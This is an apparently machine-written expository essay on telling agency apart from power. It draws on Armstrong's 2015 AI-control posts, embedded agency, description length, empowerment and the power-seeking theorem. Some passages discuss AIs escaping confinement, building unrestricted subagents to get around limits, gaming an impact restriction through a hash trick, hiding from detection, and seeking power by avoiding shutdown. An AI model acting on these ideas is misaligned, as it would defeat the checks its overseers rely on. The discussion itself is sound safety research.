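# When part of a system is an agent, and how agency differs from power

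## What it means to ask whether part of a system is an agent

An agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals. Philosophers, biologists, economists and computer scientists all use the word, mostly with people and animals in mind, as opposed to stones. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's "capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal". It gives four conditions for agency, drawn largely from earlier philosophical work: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it adjusts what it does based on them.

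These conditions are easy to check for a person. It is harder to decide where to draw an agent's boundary, because the world does not come divided into agents and surroundings. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, approaches the problem from physics. Suppose that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and settle everything that happens, with or without some chance. A volume of space with a person in it then obeys the same laws as a volume without one. This raises the worry that there are no agents, since if the laws make everything happen, the person made nothing happen. Biehl does not need to resolve this worry, because even someone who accepts it still sees a difference between the two volumes and can ask what it consists in. His example of a difference is that volumes without humans or other agents are usually much less dangerous. This is a slightly odd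 choice, because danger depends on what a volume can do to its surroundings, and a volume with an active volcano in it is dangerous too.

A subsystem is a part of a larger system that someone picks out by drawing a boundary, and everything outside the boundary is its environment. The question is which subsystems are agents or, if agency comes in degrees, how much of it each one has. A subsystem can hold together as a single thing without being an agent. Biehl proposes to count a pattern in space and time as an entity when every part of it makes every other part more probable. This fits living organisms, whose parts usually occur together, but it also fits soap bubbles, and he grants that not all entities are agents.

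An observer also cannot tell whether a whole system is an agent just by checking whether its parts are agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a machine-learning system can behave as if it had a goal even when none of its components is an agent. They add that the same person may be almost perfectly agentic in one context and as manipulable as a tool in another.

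### The agent outside the world and the agent inside it

Formal theories of rational choice mostly skip the problem of identifying the agent, because they specify it from the start. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes the standard model, in which an agent sends actions to an environment and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from such rewards, routinely use this model. Economics textbooks have their own version, in which the author stipulates who is choosing.

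*Embedded Agency* (2019) is an informal survey of the problems that arise when no part of a system is labelled as the agent. It illustrates the standard picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game and nothing in the game can change him.

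The mathematical counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist," meaning that its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the rule it uses to choose them.

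The survey's other character, Emmy, is playing real life. She is inside the thing she is trying to influence, and that changes her situation in four ways:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it.
- She can reason about herself and alter herself.
- She consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

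It is even unclear what it means for Emmy to choose. Her action is itself a fact about the environment, and she only ever takes one, so it is hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the ones she did not take. If the world contains a second Emmy with the same program and experiences, it is unclear whether her decision controls one body or two, and the answer depends on where she draws the boundary between herself and the world. Emmy may also contain other agents. A system whose goal is to save the world might set up a part of itself to make money, and that part might then pursue money at the expense of the world.

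The idea that an agent is part of the world it acts on is older than Emmy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring with extensive work on it in 2011 and 2012, and points out that the environment can spy on, manipulate or damage such an agent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes the agent's sensors, its actuators and the rule that connects them as a subset of the environment's state. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as one large computation that simulates the agent along the way.

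On any of these versions, the skin is no longer a special boundary. If organism and surroundings are both mechanisms that work on the same principles, the surface between them is not particularly different from the rest of the combined system, as *Lifeworld Analysis* puts it.

*Embedded Agency* is mostly about how Emmy should reason. An earlier question is which parts of the world are Emmy, and an observer has to answer it by looking at the whole system without labels. The observer cannot count on much help from the system's outward appearance. Stuart Armstrong remarks in his 2015 post *Detecting agents and subagents* that it would be easy to hide an agent in the natural movements of the solar system, and very hard even to define what a searcher should look for.

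### Models and their length in bits

The observer has the system's behaviour and ways of describing it. A model of a thing is a description from which someone can predict what the thing will do. Its accuracy is how closely the predictions match what happens, and its complexity is how much it takes to write the model down. Making a model more complex can always make it fit the observed behaviour more closely, but the improvement is usually not worth the added complexity. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the textbook example of fitting a curve to points on a graph. A polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass exactly through any *n* points, but it typically predicts new points from the same source very badly, because it fits the noise along with the pattern.

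The minimum description length principle puts accuracy and complexity on one scale by counting bits, the zeros and ones that it takes to write something down. For data *D* and a candidate description *H* (Grünwald calls it a hypothesis), the total cost is

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*)

Here *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state *H*, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has *H*. The second term is larger when *H* predicts the data worse, and when *H* gives probabilities, it equals −log₂ *P*(*D* | *H*). An outcome with probability 1 under *H* adds no bits, one with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/8 adds three. The best description has the smallest sum of the two terms.

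Grünwald's examples are strings of 10,000 zeros and ones. If the string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a program of 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits per character, can print it. If the string records tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. An irregular string with four times as many zeros as ones falls in between, at about 7,200 bits by the standard formula for the information in a biased coin.

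The same accounting works on physical records, such as a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can shorten the table by listing the coefficients of Newton's law, the heights, and, instead of the times themselves, the small differences between the measured times and those calculated from the law.

The method has two limits, which also affect anything built on it. First, no program can find the shortest description of every possible string. Second, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the shortest length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. That difference hardly matters for long enough data, but it can decide the result when the record of behaviour is short.

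### Describing a thing by its goal

A model of a subsystem can do without goals altogether and state only how outputs depend on inputs. To bring goals in, one needs two more terms, and Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, define both without any reference to minds. A policy is a rule that gives, for each history of past observations and actions, the probability of each possible next action. A utility function assigns a number, in their version between 0 and 1, to each history as it unfolds. If successive steps earn *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on, the policy's value is the expected total of

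*u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + …

where *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The best policy always takes an action with the highest value.

In chess, for instance, a utility function might give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, while a policy would have to specify a move, or probabilities for different moves, in every possible position. The utility function is much shorter, yet someone who knows it and the rules of the game can in principle work out the best policy, and so predict a strong player's moves without knowing how the player works internally.

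Every subsystem's behaviour maximises some utility function, so doing so can't be what makes a subsystem an agent. Abel and colleagues recall a result from Russell and Ng's work on inferring goals from behaviour: a utility function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. A goal that merely fits the behaviour is therefore no evidence of agency. The goal must also help someone predict the behaviour, and a description in terms of goals, like any other description, has a length and produces errors.

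People constantly make such predictions without mathematics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. As Dennett (1981) describes it in *True Believers*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. The alternatives are to predict its behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, or from what its designer built it to do.

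### Five cases and three questions

A definition of agency should have something to say about each of the following.

- A stone falls to the ground along a parabola.
- A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room has warmed up.
- A chess program chooses moves against an opponent who, in the example in Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, does best to ask what the most rational move would be.
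- A general has an army that carries out his orders.
- A paralysed person knows what she wants and cannot move to get it.

The most basic question is what makes part of a system an agent. The candidates that Kenton and colleagues list include behaviour that one can usefully understand as aiming at an objective, behaviour that one can compress by reference to an objective, and behaviour that adapts to reach one. They add their own requirement about how the system would respond if its actions had different effects. These definitions sound similar but are not equivalent. For example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well. Definitions that depend only on what a thing actually does may classify the rock differently from definitions that also depend on what it would have done in a wider pipe.

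A second question is whether a very simple part can be an agent. The usual example is a thermostat. Both sides agree on how it works, but they disagree about whether describing it as having goals adds anything to a one-line description of its mechanism, and about whether it has to add anything for the thermostat to count as an agent.

The remaining question is whether we can distinguish agency from power. A subsystem has power if it can have large effects on the systems that contain it, whether or not it pursues anything. Biehl's remark about dangerous volumes of space shows how easily the two are confused. Armstrong's post does too, since it proposes finding agents by their importance to the future, and one reply was that this is a definition of powerful things. The same problem arises with the general and the paralysed person. If the general lost his army, his aims might stay exactly the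 same, though he could no longer do much about them. The paralysed person is already in that position, and if we measure agency by effects on the world, we have to explain what, if anything, she has lost besides the use of her body.

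## Power as importance and as capacity to affect the rest

Armstrong's post dates from 10 March 2015 and belongs to a series on controlling artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had sponsored Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, to go on a short solo retreat and think up new ideas. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, the index to the series, he suggests a common theme: anyone who wants a system to have some property has to define it and write it into code, because the system won't have it by default.

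An AI limited to a certain number of computer cycles can build a second AI that has no such limit. Armstrong discusses this problem in *The subagent problem is really hard* (September 2015). Nobody can directly forbid the second AI without first defining what counts as an agent.

### The most important part of a slice of space-time

Armstrong thinks the agents he worries about should be easier to find than agents in general, because a superintelligent AI would have a major impact on the world. For example, if half the sky suddenly started turning into equipment for space colonisation, an AI would probably be behind it.

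To make this more precise, he imagines a slice of space-time around the moment when someone switches on such an AI. Anyone predicting the future from this slice would want to know about the AI before anything else in it. So *Detecting agents and subagents* defines the agent as the part of the slice that is most valuable to know about, or to change if that were possible. This importance definition reverses earlier proposals for keeping an AI's impact small and uses them to find the part with the largest impact.

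Importance also varies over time. Armstrong expects it to be concentrated around the run-up to the AI's creation and to peak when the AI is turned on or, if its makers had confined it, when it escapes. At a given moment in the run-up, the most important thing might therefore be a half-finished program or a signature on a budget, neither of which is an agent.

Armstrong defines "valuable" from the viewpoint of an imaginary agent, A, that only gathers resources. A receives the full details of the slice but can only send a message of limited length to a second copy of itself, which can act. Whatever A puts in the message counts as most valuable. Armstrong expects the message to mention any powerful agent, since almost all agents use up resources that A wants. In another version, A can flip some of the bits in the description of the slice, and the world changes to match. An onlooker then sees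 which bits A prefers to flip.

Defining an agent that only gathers resources takes some work. One attempt gives the agent the utility function *Xv*, where *v* is some ordinary utility function and *X* is either 1 or −1. The agent will learn the value of *X* tomorrow. Today it has no reason to raise *v*, because whatever it gains if *X* is 1 it loses if *X* is −1, but it does have a reason to become able to raise or lower *v* by a large amount.

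What the agent wants still depends on the choice of *v*. Above all, such an agent would want a seat on whatever committee sets the value of *v*, and a different *v* would mean a different committee. Making the agent ignorant of *v* as well doesn't fully solve this problem. If it has a definite probability for each goal it might turn out to have, it can average over those goals, and its actions will depend on the probabilities. So A's judgement of what is important always reflects some assumption about what is worth having.

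### Knowing about a thing and changing it

Importance and the capacity to affect the rest can differ widely, as they do for a barometer, though Armstrong joins them with an "or" in his definition, as if they would usually agree.

Suppose a storm tonight has probability 1/2, the harvest is worth 10 without a storm and nothing with one, and the barometer is never wrong. Reading the needle tells you what the harvest will be worth, but pushing it up with a finger does nothing for the harvest. Decision theorists distinguish the value of observing a variable (the value of information) from the value of setting it (the value of control).

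Armstrong's follow-up of September 2015, *Agents detecting agents*, contains a formula on which one can try this out. To estimate how important an event *W* is to a utility function *v*, he compares

*E*(*v* | *W*) with *E*(*v* | ¬*W*)

that is, the value of *v* to expect if *W* happens with the value to expect if it doesn't. Let *v* be the harvest and *W* a high reading on the barometer. The two expectations are 10 and 0, so the reading comes out exactly as important as the weather. If *W* is instead a person's pushing the needle up, both expectations are 5 and the difference is zero.

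The formula as written measures how much expectations shift when we learn that an event happened. It can still measure influence for the events Armstrong applies it to, because he picks events that lead to someone switching an AI on. Learning that such an event happened shifts expectations about as much as making it happen would, as long as nothing else important accompanies it. A barometer reading is only a symptom of the weather, so learning it shifts expectations about the weather much more than setting the needle by hand would.

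(A barometer with readers is a different matter. If a farmer brings in the hay whenever the needle drops, then pushing the needle down does change something, by way of the farmer.)

Something can also have a great capacity to affect the rest of the system without being important to report. Changing the Sun would have enormous consequences, but A would waste its message by reporting that the Sun exists, since the active copy presumably knows that already. The importance of a fact depends on what the recipient knows, and Armstrong allows for this in the follow-up by measuring importance relative to background evidence.

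Flipping bits has a similar problem, because the result depends on how the slice is described. If the description gives an asteroid's velocity as a single number, one flipped bit can send the asteroid past the Earth. If it lists the atoms one by one, A would have to alter a huge number of them. An AI on digital hardware might have its goal stored in a few bits, so a few flips would redirect it even in an atom-by-atom description. A few flips would also greatly change the effect of a detonator, or of a virus a few mutations away from spreading between people. A tight limit on the number of bits favours anything in which a small part controls a large effect, and many such things are not agents.

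### Subagents and borrowed importance

A subagent is an agent that another agent creates to pursue its aims. Armstrong thinks A could find a powerful subagent the same way it would find any other powerful agent, and he suggests several ways to tell that it is a subagent.

One test is to look for overlap. The subagent's existence is strong evidence that a powerful agent, its parent, existed in the past, so learning both facts should be worth less than the sum of their separate values. If news of the parent is worth 10 to A and news of the subagent is worth 8, both together might be worth only 11. This test is fairly weak because it shows only that one thing is evidence for another, and smoke and fire overlap in the same way.

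A better test changes what the subagent wants. Armstrong compares a world that contains the parent and the subagent with one in which a "thermodynamic miracle", a physically possible but absurdly improbable accident, has reversed the subagent's motivation. If A cares strongly which world it is in, the subagent's motivation matters in its own right. Another test changes the parent's utility function. This is very valuable if the parent still controls the subagent, because the subagent will go along with the change, but it achieves much less if the subagent has broken free. Smoke and fire have no motivation to reverse, so these tests measure something closer to agency. However, they assume we already know where in the subagent its motivation is.

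Importance can also be tracked over time. A sudden drop in one place might mean that the agent has failed or that it has created a subagent. If importance jumps to another place at the same moment, a subagent is the more likely explanation.

An AI under a restriction based on this definition would have a reason to cheat. In Armstrong's example, the AI applies a hash function, a calculation whose output changes completely with any small change to its input, to the positions of all the atoms in the solar system. If the AI based its behaviour on the output, every atom would be of great importance. Armstrong's answer is to imagine the AI gone. The atoms would then lose their importance, because it came only from the AI.

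The same thing can happen without computers. If a king tosses a coin to decide whether to go to war, then while it is in the air, the coin is about the most important object in the kingdom, both to know about and to change, even though it has no goals. It has this importance only because the king will act on the result.

Armstrong's repair has a gap, because we can "imagine the agent gone" only if we have already found the agent. We could instead remove each part in turn. The king would still matter without the coin, because he would decide some other way, but the coin wouldn't matter without the king. This test gives the right result here, but anything that matters only through other things would also fail it, including a general, who matters through his army.

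Armstrong himself thought the definition was underspecified rather than easy to hack. He argued that an AI that will have a large impact is at a disadvantage, because the moment someone turns it on is bound to be very informative.

### An asteroid and an agent in hiding

An asteroid on course for the Earth is extremely valuable to know about and to change. Unless its slice contained something more important, either half of the importance definition would count the asteroid as the agent there, even though it is a rock.

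Armstrong uses nearly the same case for a different purpose in *The subagent problem is really hard*. The best way he has found to define subagents is as "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". If there are any on Earth, a meteor that should have had a large influence on the future will have little, because they will divert it. This is almost the reverse of the March proposal, in which an agent is the thing with the most influence on the future. Armstrong's agents can be detected because something else has less influence than it should.

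He doesn't think this works as a definition either. A designer could program the subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specifies. There might also be an alien agent on the asteroid that will take over the solar system if and only if it detects no subagent on Earth, which could completely reverse the results. It is also unclear what to count. He asks about corporations, employees, a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer. In the same piece, he writes that his March post "more properly detects influential decisions", and that creating a subagent could be one of those.

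The definition wrongly counts an asteroid as an agent. It also misses some real agents, and *Agents detecting agents* comes close to explaining why it must. Armstrong imagines an expansionist agent, E, that spreads outward and fills all the space it can reach with its own things, probably including factories and tracking devices. Another agent, H, is hidden somewhere in that space. Eventually E will find H, or H will get in the way of E's plans, or H will hide so deeply that it has no visible effect on those plans. Armstrong concludes that if E finds H unimportant, H almost certainly is unimportant. He doesn't want anyone to build E, which can serve its purpose as a hypothetical.

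This is quite a good argument about influence, but it fails as a way to find agents when applied to the deeply hidden H. This H has an aim, knows that something is looking for it, and adjusts its behaviour so well that it escapes detection. It is very clearly an agent, yet the better it hides, the less this approach detects it.

The follow-up doesn't try to define agents by their importance. Armstrong starts from the observation that we can produce examples of agents even if we can't define them, and he uses the examples as a yardstick. Let *X* be an event that switches on the AI whose influence he wants to limit, *Y* an event that switches on an unrestricted maximiser with utility function *v*, and *e* the background evidence. Writing *I* for importance, he wants

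*I*(*Y* | *X*, *e*) ≫ *I*(*X* | *Y*, *e*)

When both exist, the maximiser should matter far more than the AI. He also wants *I*(*X* | *Y*, *e*) and *I*(*X* | ¬*Y*, *e*) to be about equal, so that the AI matters to the same small extent whether or not the maximiser exists. If *Y* is instead an event that leads to one person's death, the comparison limits the AI to roughly the importance of one human.

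All of this depends on choosing *v* sensibly. Suppose the maximiser wants to build staples if *X* happens and paperclips if it doesn't. Then *X* is very important to it, for reasons unrelated to what the AI does. Armstrong therefore restricts *v* to utility functions that don't depend directly on the AI, though the AI may still affect them by using up all the resources needed to maximise them. He then takes the highest importance that *X* has under any of these functions.

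At one point he needs *Y* to stand for the existence of a maximiser in general, rather than one that someone switches on in a particular way. He suggests asking whether "this object is a *v* maximiser" is a good model of the object's properties and impact. This is close to the predictive definition, on which agency depends on which models predict a thing well.

### The reply and its definition of power

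Armstrong already conceded in his first post, in March, that the definition doesn't exactly identify agents, but he added that anything it misidentifies must also be of great importance. He also expected it to miss some agents, such as satisficers, which aim for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. He remarked that a good satisficer should never register as a powerful agent, and even considered using this as the definition of a satisficer.

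The commenter who replied that this was "really a definition of powerful things" also said it was extremely relevant, and pasted in notes that included the predictive definition. Armstrong called the notes interesting and said some of this might bear on a post he planned to write about models as definitions. He published that post two weeks later.

Both of them have a point. Someone looking for dangerous AIs can tolerate the importance definition's mistakes, because an asteroid is worth finding anyway and an agent that will never affect much is safe to overlook. Armstrong is more cautious in September: he would rather have no leftover subagents, in case the definition of "not having much influence" turns out to have loopholes. But the importance definition teaches us little about what an agent is, since it classifies the asteroid as an agent and excludes the satisficer.

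The reply then defines power as the degree to which a subsystem has large effects on the systems that contain it. This is close to the half of Armstrong's definition about changing things. It excludes the barometer, which is useful to read but affects almost nothing. It also doesn't depend on what a resource-gatherer values. Turning every flower on Earth blue would be a large effect whether or not A cared about flowers.

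The plural "systems" in the definition is sensible because the same part can have a large effect on one system and none on another. For example, a chess program may determine every move for its side without affecting the room where the game is played.

There is no scale for "large", and it is unclear whether power lies in the effects a thing has or in the effects it could have. The asteroid has effects. A sleeping dictator has few, yet we wouldn't normally say that he has lost his power. If power is a capacity, as it seems to be in his case, measuring it means considering everything he could do, including the things he never will. There are two well-known ways to express that capacity as a number.

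### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much information an agent's actions can carry to its own later observations.

Take a person at a panel with four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp. Let *A* be the button she presses and *O* what she then sees. The mutual information between them, *I*(*A*; *O*), is the number of bits that someone who sees only the lamps learns, on average, about which button she pressed. (This *I* has nothing to do with Armstrong's measure of importance.) It is the average of

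log₂ [ *p*(*o* | *a*) / *p*(*o*) ]

over all pairs of a button *a* and a result *o*, with each pair counted as often as it occurs. The average depends on how often she presses each button. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the highest value that any pattern of pressing could give:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *O*)

Engineers call this quantity channel capacity and use it to describe how much information a telephone line could carry, whatever the callers talk about.

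If every action has a definite result, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results she can tell apart. Four buttons that each light a different lamp give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, only three results are left, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With no working buttons, there is only one possible result, and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Unreliable buttons also reduce empowerment. With two buttons, it drops from 1 bit to about 0.53 if the wiring swaps them one time in ten, and to 0 if it swaps them half the time. One can also look further ahead by counting the results of sequences of presses instead of single presses.

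This measure is exact, but it isn't quite what the reply meant by power, because it counts results and ignores how big they are. If the four lamps were sluice gates in a dam, each flooding a different valley, the person would still have four distinguishable results, so her empowerment would still be 2 bits.

Empowerment also counts only the effects that reach her. If she sits in a windowless room and never learns the results, her empowerment is zero even if her actions flood the valleys. This second feature is easy to change, because the mathematics doesn't require the results to reach the person who acts. One can replace *O* with someone else's behaviour and measure how much her actions could affect what that person does.

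The asteroid will have a huge effect on the Earth, but its empowerment is zero because it can do only one thing. An observer could get a large number by treating all the paths it might have taken as its actions, but the observer would then be assuming that the asteroid has actions. Whether it does is a large part of what a definition of agency was supposed to settle.

### POWER

The other measure does account for how much results matter. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their measure as POWER to distinguish it from the everyday word.

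A goal here is a reward function *R*, which gives a number for each state the world can be in. *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the best policy for someone who starts in state *s* with that goal, with the factor *γ* making later rewards count for less, as before. One then averages over many goals, drawn from a distribution *D*:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × *E* [ *V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*) ]

The term *R*(*s*) is subtracted because the person is already in state *s* and collects that reward whatever she does next. The fraction in front turns the total into a reward per step. For example, if she can get a reward of 1 at every later step whatever her goal is, the expression in the square brackets is always *γ*/(1 − *γ*), so POWER is 1.

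Suppose that each of the four buttons has its own permanent result when pressed, and that a goal assigns each result an independent random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Given a goal, she presses the button whose result has the highest number. The highest of *k* such numbers averages *k*/(*k* + 1), which gives the following values.

| Results she can choose from | Empowerment in bits | POWER |
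|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |

Even a person with no choice scores 0.50, because the only possible result satisfies some goals. So a high score doesn't have to mean that she controls anything. Most goals may be satisfied whatever she does. To see what the buttons contribute, one can subtract the score of someone in the same place without them.

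The size of an effect matters again here. Suppose each of the four valleys has a village, and each goal is for one village to stay dry, worth 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The person at the dam has to flood one valley, but for any one of these goals she can pick a different valley, so she scores 1. If she couldn't choose the valley, she would flood the wrong one a quarter of the time and score 0.75 on average, so the sluice buttons add 0.25. Buttons that light lamps add nothing, because none of the goals involves lamps. Other goals would give different numbers, and the formula's user has to decide which goals to average over.

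Armstrong's resource-gatherer has the same dependence. The agent with the goal *Xv* seeks something very close to POWER, for a distribution in which *v* and −*v* each have probability 1/2. In a place where *v* will be 10 whatever it does, it is equally likely to get 10 or −10, so it expects 0. In a place from which it can take *v* to either 10 or −10, it expects 10. It therefore goes to the second place, even though it currently has no interest in *v* itself.

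Turner and colleagues prove a more general result about agents that do know their goals. Their result applies to environments with certain symmetries, which many environments have if the agent can be shut down or destroyed. In these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. For example, an agent might have to choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to three, and then stay in whichever room it picks. If its ranking of the four rooms is random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. An agent that pursues its goal well will therefore usually go where it has more choice.

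This connection between agency and power helps explain why Armstrong could hope to find one by looking for the other. But the theorem is only about how goals lead to power, so it gives no reason to think that whatever has power got it by pursuing a goal, or pursues one now.

### Buttons that someone presses at random

Suppose someone at the dam presses its four buttons at random, each a quarter of the time, without knowing what they do or wanting to find out, and valleys flood as a result. By the reply's definition, this person has a great deal of power. Someone predicting the region's future would want to know which buttons this person presses before almost anything else.

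The exact measures are also the same for someone who presses the buttons at random as for the person who knew what she was doing. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because it depends on the best way of pressing the buttons, not the actual way. With four distinguishable results, the mutual information between presses and results reaches its maximum only when all four buttons are equally likely, as they are in random pressing. It is zero for a person who wants to flood one particular valley and presses only that button. POWER is also unchanged, because it is a property of the state, whoever occupies it.

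The random presser's actions do not depend on what he sees. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a 2025 paper by Abel and colleagues, also gives a measure of plasticity, the extent to which an agent's observations influence its later actions. The paper defines it with the same kind of information measure as empowerment, but with the direction of influence reversed. Its main result is that the two are in tension, so a designer who wants a lot of one may have to give up some of the other.

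The random presser has no plasticity, because his presses would be the same whatever he saw. The barometer is the opposite case. If its "action" is the position of the needle, that action depends almost entirely on the surrounding air and has no effect on it.

Most things that we call agents affect the rest of their system and are affected by it, but the same is true of an amplifier whose microphone is in the same room as its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the loudspeaker's sound, which the amplifier then feeds back to the loudspeaker. The amplifier howls when someone turns the volume up too far, but it isn't trying to achieve anything, so this mutual dependence may not be enough to make something an agent.

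## Agency as what short, accurate models predict

The commenter who answered Armstrong in 2015 proposed defining a subsystem's agency as the degree to which good models of it predict its behaviour through its high-level effects on the world around it. This definition distinguishes the person who presses the dam's buttons at random from someone with a purpose, which importance and power do not. Each random press takes 2 bits to record, and knowing which valleys flood doesn't reduce that. If someone is trying to flood the northern valley, anyone who knows her aim and the wiring can predict what she will press, even after an electrician swaps the wires and tells her.

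### From good descriptions to agency

The commenter calls a description good if it is unusually accurate for its complexity, and gives the example of "spherical" for the shape of the Earth. The Earth is about 0.3 per cent wider across the equator than from pole to pole, so the word is slightly wrong, but "cubical" is about as long and much more wrong. A longer, more accurate description that mentions the flattening is also good. A thing can therefore have several good models of different lengths.

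A description of a part is harder to judge, because what the part does usually depends on the rest of the system. Nobody can predict a chess program's moves from a description of the program without knowing what the opponent plays. The commenter solves this by adding a perfect description of the rest of the system and judging the resulting description of the whole. Any errors in it must then come from the description of the part.

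The commenter gave no formula, but the minimum description length principle suggests one. Let *H* be the description of the part, *E* the perfect description of its environment and *D* the record of what happens. The whole then costs

*L*(*E*) + *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*, *E*)

The first term is the same whatever *H* is, so it drops out when we compare two descriptions of the same part.

An effect is high-level if we can state it without the details of how it comes about. For example, "Black is checkmated" is true of an enormous number of final positions. A model predicts behaviour through such an effect if it starts from what the part will bring about and works back to what the part will do. A part has a lot of agency if the good models of it work this way, and little if they predict its behaviour directly from causes.

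On this view, agency is a matter of degree. It also depends on the system's surroundings, since a chess program has much agency only while it is connected to a game. The commenter added that very simple systems can't have much agency.

The commenter also admitted that the definition replaces one difficult notion with several imprecise ones ("degree to which", "good models" and "high-level effects"), but thought these would be easier to work with than agency itself and that exact formulas would be a distraction at that stage. This is reasonable for a set of notes, but it makes the definition hard to test, because anyone who disagrees with a result can blame the way someone made these terms precise.

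### A game of a hundred moves

In a hypothetical example, a chess program makes 100 moves and has 30 legal options each time. Simply listing its moves takes log₂ 30, or about 4.91, bits per move, for a total of about 491 bits.

Suppose the program always plays one of the three moves most likely to lead to a win. Someone who knows this only has to record which of the three it played. That takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per move, which is about 158 bits for the game. If stating the goal takes another 50 bits, the total is 208 bits, less than half the length of the list.

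A less accurate model can still do well. In the third row below, the program plays a move outside the best three one time in twenty, and in the last row the model only narrows the choice to six moves.

| Model of the program | Bits to state the goal | Bits to record the moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, only a list | 0 | 491 | 491 |
| Always one of the best three | 50 | 158 | 208 |
| One of the best three, 95% of the time | 50 | 203 | 253 |
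| Always one of the best six | 50 | 258 | 308 |

The numbers are made up, but they are close to Dennett's guesses about real chess. In *True Believers*, he estimates that perhaps half a dozen legal moves in a typical position have any merit. In a footnote in *Real Patterns* (1991), he estimates that ninety percent of the legal moves can be eliminated, which would leave 3 out of 30.

None of these models can predict the program's next move. Even the best leaves 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. But if the program is much stronger than its opponent, we can predict quite safely that it will win. If it wins 98 games out of 100, learning that it has won another gives us only about 0.03 bits of information, while specifying each move still takes 1.58 bits. Predictions usually get worse the further ahead we look, because small errors add up. Here they don't, because the program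 chooses each move in order to win, whatever has happened so far.

In an example of Dennett's, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and learns that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks for a bottle of wine. Someone who overhears her can predict that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate, among much else, how the car slows down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The eavesdropper can make the prediction without knowing about the intersection.

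The 50 bits in the chess example are probably too few, because nobody can work out the best moves from the rules and the goal alone. A usable model also needs a method of ranking moves. Knowing that the move is among the best three out of 30 saves log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits each time, so a 50-bit model has saved more bits than its own length after 16 moves. If the ranking method brings the model to 5,000 bits, this takes about 1,500 moves, or fifteen games of this length. The program would then have no agency by this measure if it were judged on only one game.

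### Real patterns

Dennett's view of belief has the same structure as the predictive definition. He holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. This does not make everything a believer. We could predict that the lectern he is speaking from will stay put by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The description in terms of beliefs and desires is longer than "it stays put" and predicts nothing more.

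Interpretations like this are easy to find. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that if something keeps a system within a set of good states, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses, though the beliefs may be trivial. So a description in terms of beliefs, like one in terms of a utility function, has to improve predictions enough to justify its length.

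*Real Patterns* applies this test to patterns in general. Dennett shows six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all of them by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which gives five black bars, and then adding different amounts of random noise. Someone can send such a picture by listing all the dots, which takes 900 bits, or by giving the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone can find that description.

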